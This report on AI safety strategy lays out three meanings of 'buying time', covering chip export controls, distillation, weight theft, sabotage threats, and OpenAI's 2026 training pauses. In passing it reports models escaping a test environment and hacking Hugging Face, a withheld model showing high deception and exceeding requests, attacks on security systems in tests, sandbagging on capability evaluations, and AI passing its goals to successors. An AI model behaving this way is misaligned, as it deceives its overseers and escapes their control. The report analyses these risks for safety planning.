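# Three Meanings of "Buying Time" in AI Safety Strategy

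## What are the three things "buying time" can mean?

In debates about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), "buying time" means any step meant to leave more time for safety work before dangerous AI exists. It can mean delaying a competitor, as when a government blocks chip exports, or delaying oneself, as when a company holds back its next model. It can also mean trying to finish the safety work sooner without delaying anyone, as when a funder pays for more safety researchers. These steps have different drawbacks, and one often cannot replace another.

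### Basic terms

The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI systems, released or not, and the work of building stronger ones. Developers build these systems mostly by training them. A learning procedure runs over very large amounts of text, code and practice problems, adjusting the system's internal numbers until it performs well. Training and running AI takes *compute*, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Frontier developers need a great deal of it, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that it comes from a very specific supply chain. Anyone who wants to restrain AI development can therefore target something physical.

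*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers shape a modern system's goals through training rather than programming them directly, so a system that behaved well in training may have learned a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour there. *Defences* are protections outside the AI system, such as patched software, disease surveillance and working institutions. Safety work includes both because the dangers differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, where a perfectly obedient system can still do harm, and puts loss of control under malfunctions.

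A *lead* is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival while both are advancing. In November 2026, for instance, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag of Chinese models behind their competitors at up to nine months. *Catch-up time* is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped, which may well differ from the lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), which discusses a possible American slowdown, divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The gap during a slowdown would depend on how much of that American contribution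 continued.

### Why safety work might not be ready

A company can learn how to build a more capable system before anyone learns how to make that system safe. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, whose 2022 essay made "buying time" a separate category, gave two reasons why more researchers may not prevent this. Some alignment research may be serial, with each result needed before work on the next can begin, so extra people cannot shorten the sequence. Some also depends on knowing which designs and training methods developers will use, which becomes clear only when dangerous systems are close to being built.

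AI systems that do alignment research would help with the shortage of human researchers, but they would still need time to do it, as Carlsmith notes.

By 2026, leading figures in the field were describing the problem as current. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, called the gap between the pace of AI and society's ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had long favoured investing in risk prevention while continuing to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that this was no longer enough and that developers should slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

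All three meanings presuppose that dangerous AI would otherwise arrive before the methods to make it safe. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez explicitly assumed that human-level AI was perhaps 5 to 15 years away in 2022, and that the alignment problem was too hard for existing approaches. Someone who expects alignment to be easy, or expects the methods to arrive first, has little reason to buy time in any sense. The size of the danger can also vary. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

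### How the phrase spread

People had surely used the idiom "buying time" about AI before, but it became the name of a kind of work in November 2022, when Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged alignment researchers to do less technical research and more of this work. They thought that about 20% of alignment researchers were doing it and recommended 40% to 60%.

Their main argument was that someone who does alignment research for a year contributes one year of work, while someone who delays dangerous AI by a year gives an extra year to every alignment researcher, including the few best ones, whom the three thought might be worth 50 to 100 median researchers each. The commenter Linch raised an objection under a second copy of the essay, Akash's *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), guessing that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people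 advancing AI capabilities. With 300 researchers, a year of average alignment work adds as much research as a delay of one three-hundredth of a year, a little over a day. But if one person can cancel the work of only one of the 30,000, a year of effort delays AI by about 17 minutes. Linch concluded that a person would have to be some 100 times better at buying time than at alignment research for the switch to be worthwhile.

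The one-for-one cancellation is crude, since a law or a persuaded executive can stop many people at once. Still, the calculation compares delaying dangerous AI with achieving safety sooner, and the answer depends on the resources each requires.

The essay used "buying time" for several kinds of delay. Safety tests might reveal alarming behaviour in a lab's new model and lead that lab to wait. Publication policies might slow the whole field by keeping research advances from spreading. Obstacles to new entrants would hold back followers and lengthen the leaders' lead. Larsen and colleagues also hoped that worried labs would move capabilities researchers to alignment. They listed this as a benefit other than buying time, although it would both slow the lab and speed up the safety work.

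The differences came out when Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez answered objections. One objection was that if the more careful labs slow down, a less careful one may overtake them. They guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and similar labs were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They granted that if scale matters most, so that a few very large projects lead, slowing only the most cautious of those would probably do net harm, but they considered a slowdown of the whole field robustly good. Larsen thought this trade-off was the strongest argument against their proposal. One commenter wrote that buying time "isn't a very useful category" and preferred to discuss model evaluations, governance and outreach separately.

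The next month, a second influential essay, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), asked why people who feared extinction from AI so rarely considered delaying it. Grace counted three things as slowing down dangerous AI: slower progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier research to other research, and a halt to particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. These categories describe which research is affected but not whose, so Grace's list of practical methods includes some that slow rivals and some that slow one's own side. Limiting compute through rules on production and trade can hold back a rival, as can a lab's decision to publish less of its useful research. Declining to work on AI capabilities slows one's own side. Moving investment from large, poorly understood systems to understanding them slows one line of work and advances another.

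In 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman treated slowing AI as a set of separate variables, including which developers a measure slows and when the delay occurs. In his series *Slowing AI*, he concludes that buying time now mostly doesn't trade off against buying time later, except for leading labs, which can use up a lead only once. By July 2026, people were discussing "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast the frontier advances. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had backed a petition for it.

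### Three dates

The three meanings of "buying time" differ in which date a measure moves: when a given developer or country reaches a dangerous level of capability, when its nearest rival does, or when safety methods good enough for that level are ready.

*Slowing rivals* means making other developers or countries reach a given capability later. *Slowing oneself* means reaching it later by one's own choice or under one's own rules. *Speeding safety* means making safety research and defences advance faster relative to capabilities, so that the methods are ready sooner. These categories help identify what a proposal would change, but some proposals fit more than one.

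Which meaning applies depends on whose position one takes. For the United States, a law that binds every American developer is a case of slowing oneself. For a single American company, the same law would delay its own date and its domestic rivals' dates together, but might not change its Chinese rivals' dates. A treaty between the two countries would delay both sides' dates.

The date on which safety is "ready" also needs defining. In a comment on the essay by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, TW123 objected that the problem is never solved at a particular moment, because more can always be done to make AI reliable. Another reader replied that a threshold is enough, and proposed a less than 10% chance that AI kills more than a billion people within five years of the development of human-level AI. On that reading, safety is ready when the estimated risk falls below the level people have agreed to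 accept, so a stricter level means a later date.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the leader reaches dangerous capability 18 months from today and its rival reaches it at month 24. The safety methods needed for that capability are ready at month 27. The leader therefore has a 6-month lead over its rival but reaches dangerous capability 9 months before the safety methods are ready.

| Measure | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Safety ready | Lead | Leader too early by |
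| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 24 | 27 | 6 | 9 |
| Slow the rival by 6 months | 18 | 30 | 27 | 12 | 9 |
| Slow oneself by 6 months | 24 | 24 | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Make safety work 1.5 times as fast | 18 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Rival 3 months later, leader 6 months later, safety 1.125 times as fast | 24 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 0 |

Slowing the rival doubles the lead but leaves the 9-month gap unchanged, because the leader still reaches dangerous capability at month 18 with unfinished safety methods. The longer lead does give the leader the option of slowing itself as well. With the rival at month 30, the leader could hold back until month 27 and still be 3 months ahead.

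If the leader slows itself by 6 months, it narrows the gap between its own arrival and the safety methods from 9 months to 3, but uses up its whole lead (Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead"). If it waited another 3 months, the methods would be ready when it arrived, but the world still wouldn't be safe, because the rival would have arrived at month 24, 3 months before the methods were ready.

The general conditions are short. Let the leader delay itself by *x* months, let the rival's delay be *y* months, and let safety work run *f* times as fast from today. For the methods to be ready in time for both parties, two things must hold:

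27/*f* ≤ 18 + *x*

27/*f* ≤ 24 + *y*

The lead becomes 6 + *y* − *x* months, where *x* is the leader's delay and *y* is the rival's. Slowing one developer cannot make the other's arrival safe, because the leader's condition does not include *y* and the rival's does not include *x*. Only *f* appears in both. If safety work cannot go any faster, the leader has to slow by 9 months and the rival by 3, and they arrive at the same time. Keeping the original 6-month lead would require both to slow by 9 months.

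In the mixed case in the last row, each measure can be smaller. A 12.5% gain in speed brings the safety date forward from month 27 to month 24, and the leader waits until then. The rival would otherwise arrive in the same month, but its 3-month delay preserves a lead.

The table does not prove that speeding up safety research is the best use of resources, because making research 50% faster may be far harder than securing a 6-month delay. If the work is serial, money may not achieve that speedup at all. The dates also depend on each other more than the example assumes. If the leader slows down by stopping experiments that alignment researchers rely on, and the safety date also slips by 6 months, to month 33, then the leader arrives at month 24, still 9 months before the safety methods are ready, and has lost its lead. A link between the developers can also help the leader. If the rival gets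 part of its capability by distilling the leader's models, a slower leader gives it less to learn from, which may delay the rival too. The example also assumes that the rival would use the safety methods once they exist.

### How Carlsmith divides the problem

Carlsmith's well-known three-part division is easy to confuse with the three dates. In the third essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he says each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer must keep its capability frontier inside its safety range, and three "security factors" help it do so. *Safety progress* extends the range. *Risk evaluation* tracks where the range ends and where the next step would lead. *Capability restraint* stops or steers development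 that would leave the range.

His analogy is an expedition into a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

The security factors are abilities that a developer or a civilisation needs, while the three meanings of buying time are changes to a schedule. The factor Carlsmith calls safety progress roughly matches speeding safety, but it also includes hardening the wider world against attack. He puts the quality of institutions in an additional catch-all factor called "backdrop capacity", so what this report calls defences falls partly under each factor.

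Risk evaluation doesn't change any of the dates by itself, but it helps people learn what they are. If the leader in the example wrongly believed that the safety methods would be ready at month 20, it might slow itself by only 2 months and arrive 7 months before the methods were ready. With better evaluation, it would have known that it needed a longer delay, but the delay would have been no easier and the methods would have taken just as long to develop.

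Capability restraint includes both kinds of slowing. Carlsmith's examples include a developer's own caution and limits on the compute, money or talent available to some developer. His later essay separates individual restraint, which one party can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several parties slow down because of what they do to one another or because of an outside authority. This doesn't match the distinction between slowing oneself and slowing rivals either, since a treaty that slows everybody and export controls that one country imposes on another can both be collective. It may be right to group both kinds of slowing together when asking whether humanity is able to stop at all. For the leader in the example, though, a treaty that delayed both sides by 6 months would leave it 3 months too early with its lead intact, while export controls that delayed only the rival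 by 6 months would still leave it 9 months too early.

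## How can rivals be slowed, and how much time does that give?

The United States relies mainly on export controls to delay Chinese AI developers. It can also make American models harder to copy or steal, and it could threaten to sabotage Chinese projects.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. IFP says recommendations 15 to 21 are meant to extend the American lead, so that the country has more time and leverage to manage those risks. It estimates the lead over China at about 8 months and thinks policy might, in the best case, extend it to more than two years.

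### Chips and the machines that make them

Controls on finished chips keep Chinese developers from buying them, and controls on chip-making equipment keep Chinese factories from producing substitutes. Both limit the compute available to Chinese developers. IFP estimates that the equipment controls have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power.

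American developers can use only about ten times as much compute as Chinese developers, because American chips still reach Chinese companies. The US government approves some sales, including Nvidia's H200 chip, and smugglers bring in others. Foreign chip factories may be producing for Chinese front companies. Chinese developers can also legally rent the best chips through cloud services abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

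IFP wants Congress and the Commerce Department to close these gaps. It backs the MATCH Act, which would extend controls on an important class of chip-printing machines to all of China (recommendation 15). It also backs bills to write the chip restrictions into law and to require chips to verify their location, which would make smuggling harder (recommendation 16). Under recommendation 18, chipmakers would keep track of their customers and the government would build a register of chips. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead.

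A hardware advantage that large gives only months because effective compute grows so fast. IFP suggests that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. Suppose each side's compute also doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. Effective compute then grows fortyfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 7.5 months, and one with a hundredth would take about 15 months. This rough calculation assumes both sides learn of the more efficient methods at the same time. If the leader can keep them secret, the delay is longer.

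Anthropic has campaigned for these controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), credited the controls with a major part of the American lead. Both speak for a company that competes with Chinese developers, though IFP holds a similar view.

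### Copied answers and stolen weights

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. It lets a rival avoid most of the compute that frontier developers use for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap this way, as Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about 7 months to the lead.

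A company can refuse suspicious customers. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had banned companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China. Recommendation 17 would let American developers share information about suspected distillers without fear of antitrust law, and would have a federal AI testing centre help write common safeguards. The recommendation also relies on chip controls to limit the size of rivals' models, because a small model can learn less from a large one. These measures would probably make copying slower and more expensive but not end it, because a developer that sells access to its model still has to answer some customers' queries.

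Stealing a model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training produces, would do far more damage to a lead. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it. IFP believes that well-funded, state-backed hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. Recommendation 19 calls for guidelines that meet the top two of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and for a government data centre built to that standard. RAND estimates that a small demonstration would cost $37–50 million and a larger facility $277–345 million.

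Securing model weights keeps a single theft from wiping out most of today's lead, though it doesn't lengthen that lead. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project pointed out that if American companies race to superhuman AI with their present security, China might get the same capabilities right afterwards. The group suggested that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead.

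Recommendations 20 and 21 call for more electricity and easier construction of data centres in the United States, partly because China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year. Neither would slow anyone, but if American companies used the extra compute to build stronger models, the lead would grow because the leader arrived sooner. In the earlier worked example, a leader that arrived 3 months sooner would have a 9-month lead instead of 6, but would arrive 12 months before the safety methods were ready instead of 9. IFP hopes that companies with a longer lead would move compute from automated AI research to alignment and security, though neither recommendation requires it.

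### Threats of sabotage

Countries might also keep one another's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that goes too far. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses this possibility, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had named "mutual assured AI malfunction". If the threat is credible, nobody has to carry it out. An attacker might begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a model's training, and in the extreme case destroy data centres or chip factories. The American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme are one precedent.

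For this to work, each country must be able to detect a forbidden project and disrupt it before it succeeds. That may be feasible while frontier training takes many thousands of chips. But if a little extra training can make an existing model dangerous, there may be no warning. Sabotage may also become harder each time, as the target repairs the weakness the last attack used.

The threat also conflicts with securing model weights. Barnett and Scher note that a project's security would need to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough for a rival government to see its progress and interfere. A data centre built to RAND's highest security standard might protect the lead better but make the threat less credible.

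Unlike export controls, threats of this kind also hold back the country that makes them, because its rivals can threaten it too. They may delay both sides without giving either a longer lead. Barnett and Scher are very unsure how stable the arrangement would be and rate its risk of war as high. They add that countries no longer afraid of each other's AI might still rush to build it for economic reasons.

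### A follower that learns from the leader

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how a follower catches up. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that knowledge from the frontier reaches it. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains:

follower's progress = own research + share closed per month × gap

If *L* is the leader's capability and *R* is the follower's, the full equation is

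d*R*/d*t* = *a* · e^(*γt*) · *φ*(*R*)/*φ*(0) + *δ* · max(*L* − *R*, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed *a*, grows at rate *γ* as the follower gets more compute, and grows further as better models make research more productive, an effect measured by *φ*. In the second term, *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The "max" means diffusion stops once the follower catches up, because there is nothing left to learn from the leader.

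This explains why catch-up time can be longer than the lead. Suppose the gap is 100 units, and the follower gains a constant 3.4 units a month from its own research and, at first, 13.2 from diffusion. While the leader also moves at 16.6 units a month, the gap stays at 100 units, a lead of 6 months. If the leader then stops, the follower has less to learn from the leader each month. After 6 months it still has 31 units to go, and its speed has fallen to 7.5 units a month. It needs about 6 more months to catch up.

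For this simple case Gan derives

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

where *u* is progress from diffusion divided by progress from own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example *u* is about 3.9. The more the follower depended on diffusion, the longer catch-up time becomes relative to the lead. Without diffusion, and with research at a constant speed, the two would be equal.

The full model includes growing compute and more productive research. In its main calibration, the follower is 6 months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

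These figures are a scenario's assumptions and the results calculated from them, not measurements of China. The AI Futures Project estimated a lead of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of about a year. Gan took a 6-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from those judgments and calculated how much diffusion they imply, so the 81% is not independent evidence for the 12-month catch-up time. In the simpler version of the model, a 4-month lead with the same catch-up time implies that 94% of progress comes from diffusion, and an 8-month lead implies 58%.

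The 12 months may be too long. In the main calibration, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, but IFP estimates that China has about 10%. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 10% of the compute would support about 0.32 of the leader's research speed. Gan also tried stronger followers that start 6 months behind. One with 0.27 of the leader's research speed catches up in 9.1 months, and one with 0.42 catches up in 7.6 months. IFP's figure would put China between the two.

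### What the cuts would gain

Gan also calculated how long the follower would need if policy slowed one of the two sources of progress, research or diffusion. Slower research represents restrictions on hardware, and slower diffusion represents better protection of the leader's methods.

| Change to the follower | Months to catch a halted leader |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 12 |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 |
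| Speed of own research cut by 25% | 13.5 |
| Rate of diffusion halved | 14.9 |

Even the largest of these cuts gains less than 3 months. A follower that learns more slowly from a halted leader still has its own research, which accounts for most of its progress near the end. When catch-up time is twice the lead, small changes to either channel have about the same effect, and a 10% cut in either adds roughly 0.6 months.

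The table assumes that the leader stops with its original 6-month lead, so it understates how much time an early measure can gain. In the constant-speed example, the equations imply that if diffusion is halved while the leader keeps moving, the lead would grow from 6 months to about 9 after a year and approach 12 in the long run. Halving the follower's own research instead would eventually raise the lead to only about 6.8 months. If diffusion is as important as Gan's scenario assumes, measures against it should start well before the leader plans to slow down.

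Chip controls can act on both sources, so the comparison does not show that they are weak. A follower with less compute does less research and, if IFP is right about small models, gets less out of distillation. The equation leaves out theft of weights, which could close most of the gap in a day. Gan doesn't model the cost or feasibility of any of the cuts.

### How far behind is China?

Recent estimates of the US lead over China in AI range from almost nothing to most of a year. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had declared the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. Also in April, Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's best models were still several months or more behind.

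The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the US–China performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Kimi K3 followed in July, and *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". A Mozilla report put Chinese models with downloadable weights four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). IFP's figure of eight months is at the higher end, near the nine months Ahmed gave in November as a possible maximum.

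Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. A difference of a few percent in test scores is a poor guide to how many months behind a model is, especially when the best models are close to the maximum score. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. The same model can look close or far behind depending on the comparison. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the level of one closed American model within 93 days. The best closed models were still 11 to 12 points ahead on a separate index.

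It is still unclear how much export controls have slowed Chinese developers. The controls have clearly limited the supply of chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach that may reduce performance. But the gap in test scores narrowed while controls were in force. The controls may not work, or smuggling, rented chips and distillation may have offset their effect. Nobody can observe how far China would have got without controls. Kimi K3 is consistent with both explanations, because Moonshot apparently needed American chips and the controls didn't keep it from getting access to them.

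### Could slowing rivals backfire?

Critics argue that cutting off American chips gives China a reason to make its own. Anthropic answered in a May 2026 policy paper that the United States and its allies already have a commanding position and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The Decoder reported that the paper cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's total compute reaches only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

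These figures suggest that China won't replace American chips soon, though they don't show that it is failing to build a chip industry, since Huawei's share could halve while its production grew. IFP also notes that even China's limited production has depended on American and allied equipment. The objection is therefore stronger against controls on chips alone than against controls on both chips and equipment.

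Slowing a rival may also make it hostile. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If Beijing saw AI controls as an attempt to dominate it, it might refuse limits it would otherwise accept. IFP instead expects a longer lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations, and recommends that the two governments prepare shared safety guidelines and ways to check compliance. Amodei would have democracies deny chips to their adversaries while welcoming any country that meets their standards, in the hope that the whole world eventually joins.

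Neither reply shows that China would respond as hoped, but some measures are more provocative than others. Protecting one's own model weights takes nothing from China that it had a right to, while chip controls limit its industry and threats of sabotage could lead to war. A government that wants an agreement later therefore has good reason to start by securing its own weights.

A rival that fears falling behind may also hurry. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that this fear could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported. According to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the United States and China were still racing in September even as both expressed concern. Gan's calculations leave out this reaction because they fix the follower's plans in advance. If the follower responded by increasing its research by 10%, it would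 regain about 0.6 months.

Chan's testimony suggests that China may have been in less of a hurry than many Americans assume. He said its policymakers were trying to use AI throughout industry and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence. That may weaken the case for slowing China, and harsh controls might change its priorities. But controls also limit how much a worried government can speed up, since it cannot quickly buy the chips it lacks. It could still free up compute by doing less safety work, which might make its AI more dangerous without making it arrive sooner.

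## What does it take for a developer to slow its own frontier work?

Slowing a rival gives the leader room to wait, but the leader still has to choose to wait. A developer can hold back on training stronger models, using its newest models for AI research, or releasing models to the public. Limiting training or research use delays frontier progress, but delaying a release usually doesn't.

### Why the frontier moves without a release

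In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and that the model went beyond what people had asked without checking back. The decision kept those problems away from customers, but the model already existed, so the frontier had already moved, and the company could still train a successor. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) notes that OpenAI had also held back an early GPT model in 2019 as too dangerous, and the company later launched ChatGPT.

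An unreleased model can do damage from inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that a model OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named played a key role, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

A company can also use its models to build the next ones. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was the first OpenAI model trained with significant help from other models in supervising the process, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The more of this work models do, the more a limit on their use in research would slow development.

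Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it. A delayed release may therefore slow rivals without slowing the developer's own frontier work.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also slowed some of its training and research, as it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security and monitoring. Its largest planned frontier run stayed on hold for longer.

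The upcoming Astra model gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, which matches safeguards to capabilities, reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

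OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some small experimental runs. By then it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

The delay to the frontier was therefore probably a matter of weeks. OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If staff can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity that caused it. The slowdown also interrupted some safety research, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first.

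It is harder to credit the pause with better alignment. In a test designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding security systems, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI attributed Astra's alignment to several long-running projects. The gain also didn't carry over reliably to the next model, GPT-6.1, which behaved more deceptively than Astra.

Anthropic did not join the pause. That same week, it said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. According to its revised policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the world could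 become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that is. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called a unilateral temporary pause insufficient and urged governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

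### Four rules a government could impose

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to make American companies slow down. The government would start with the simplest and move towards rules that are better in theory but harder to administer.

A *full temporary pause* would stop all improvement of frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would keep them earning money but leave no compute for frontier training. Companies could still stockpile data for later training and make existing models cheaper to run. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce a rule that lets training resume.

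*Minimum compute shares* would let a little training continue. A company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check how it uses its compute.

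A company would have to agree not to get round this rule by having an outside firm generate training data and send it back, or by training on its customers' conversations. It would also have to publish what it did with the safety share, to discourage capabilities research disguised as safety work. The government would test models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. Companies could train their models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing how far it improves.

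Under a *nine-month rule*, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model doing the work had finished training at least 9 months earlier. They could still train and sell newer models in the meantime, so the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. Auditors would have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but companies could try to pass off forbidden work as exempt. If that became a serious problem, the group would drop the exceptions. The group recommends choosing either this rule or the compute shares.

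A *cap on assessed risk* is the group's best guess at the ideal. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations would cause a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would limit a weighted average of their estimates. The group's illustrative limit is an average of about 1% a month for each of three companies. The group starts from a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed and supposes that the rule could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It calls 1% enormously high by aviation standards but thinks companies might still find the limit extremely difficult to meet.

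Unlike a compute limit, the cap would reward a company for lowering its assessed risk. The company could do this by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model it had caught trying to pass its goals to its successor. A company with strong evidence of safety could go faster.

But a risk estimate is harder to check than a share of compute. Companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The assessors would also need to agree on what they were estimating, including when a takeover becomes irreversible. That might happen when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, long before anyone has died. The cap may also lead companies to neglect long-term alignment research, because they could meet it by keeping near-term risk low.

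### Early months and late months

The AI Futures Project cares most about the *takeoff period*, the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. It expects progress to accelerate during this period as AI takes over more of the research. The four rules add time at different points.

Suppose takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, 12 for the first half of the progress and 6 for the second. A compute limit that halved the speed of research throughout would add 12 months to the first half and 6 to the second. Most of the extra time would come early, while the AI was weaker. A country that could accept only a year of delay would have used it all by the time the second half began.

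The nine-month rule adds relatively more time late in AI development, when models improve quickly and a nine-month-old model is far behind the newest. When models improve slowly, the older model is almost as useful for research, so the rule has little effect. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule easily, since they would expect it to slow very little. A risk cap could add an even larger share of its time late, because it tightens as the danger grows. A full pause adds time at whatever point the government imposes it.

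The group prefers to buy time late because moving too quickly is more dangerous then, and smarter AI can do more useful work on alignment and governance during the delay. For both reasons, it thinks a well-run risk cap would work better than a fixed compute share or the nine-month rule.

Its argument for buying time late has exceptions. If a company's security is poor, keeping its models less capable for longer limits what rivals can steal or distil. Waiting for the best moment is also risky, because a government may change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has automated coding until more dangerous systems exist. Slowing early sets a precedent and teaches officials how to do it, even if the months gained are worth less than later ones.

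Members of the group gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for when coding would be automated, and all wanted aggressive pacing from about that point. They disagreed about starting it in August 2026, which some thought clearly good and others thought neutral or only weakly good. All supported moderate trials, especially a requirement to spend 5–20% of compute on safety.

### Does progress rebound after a slowdown?

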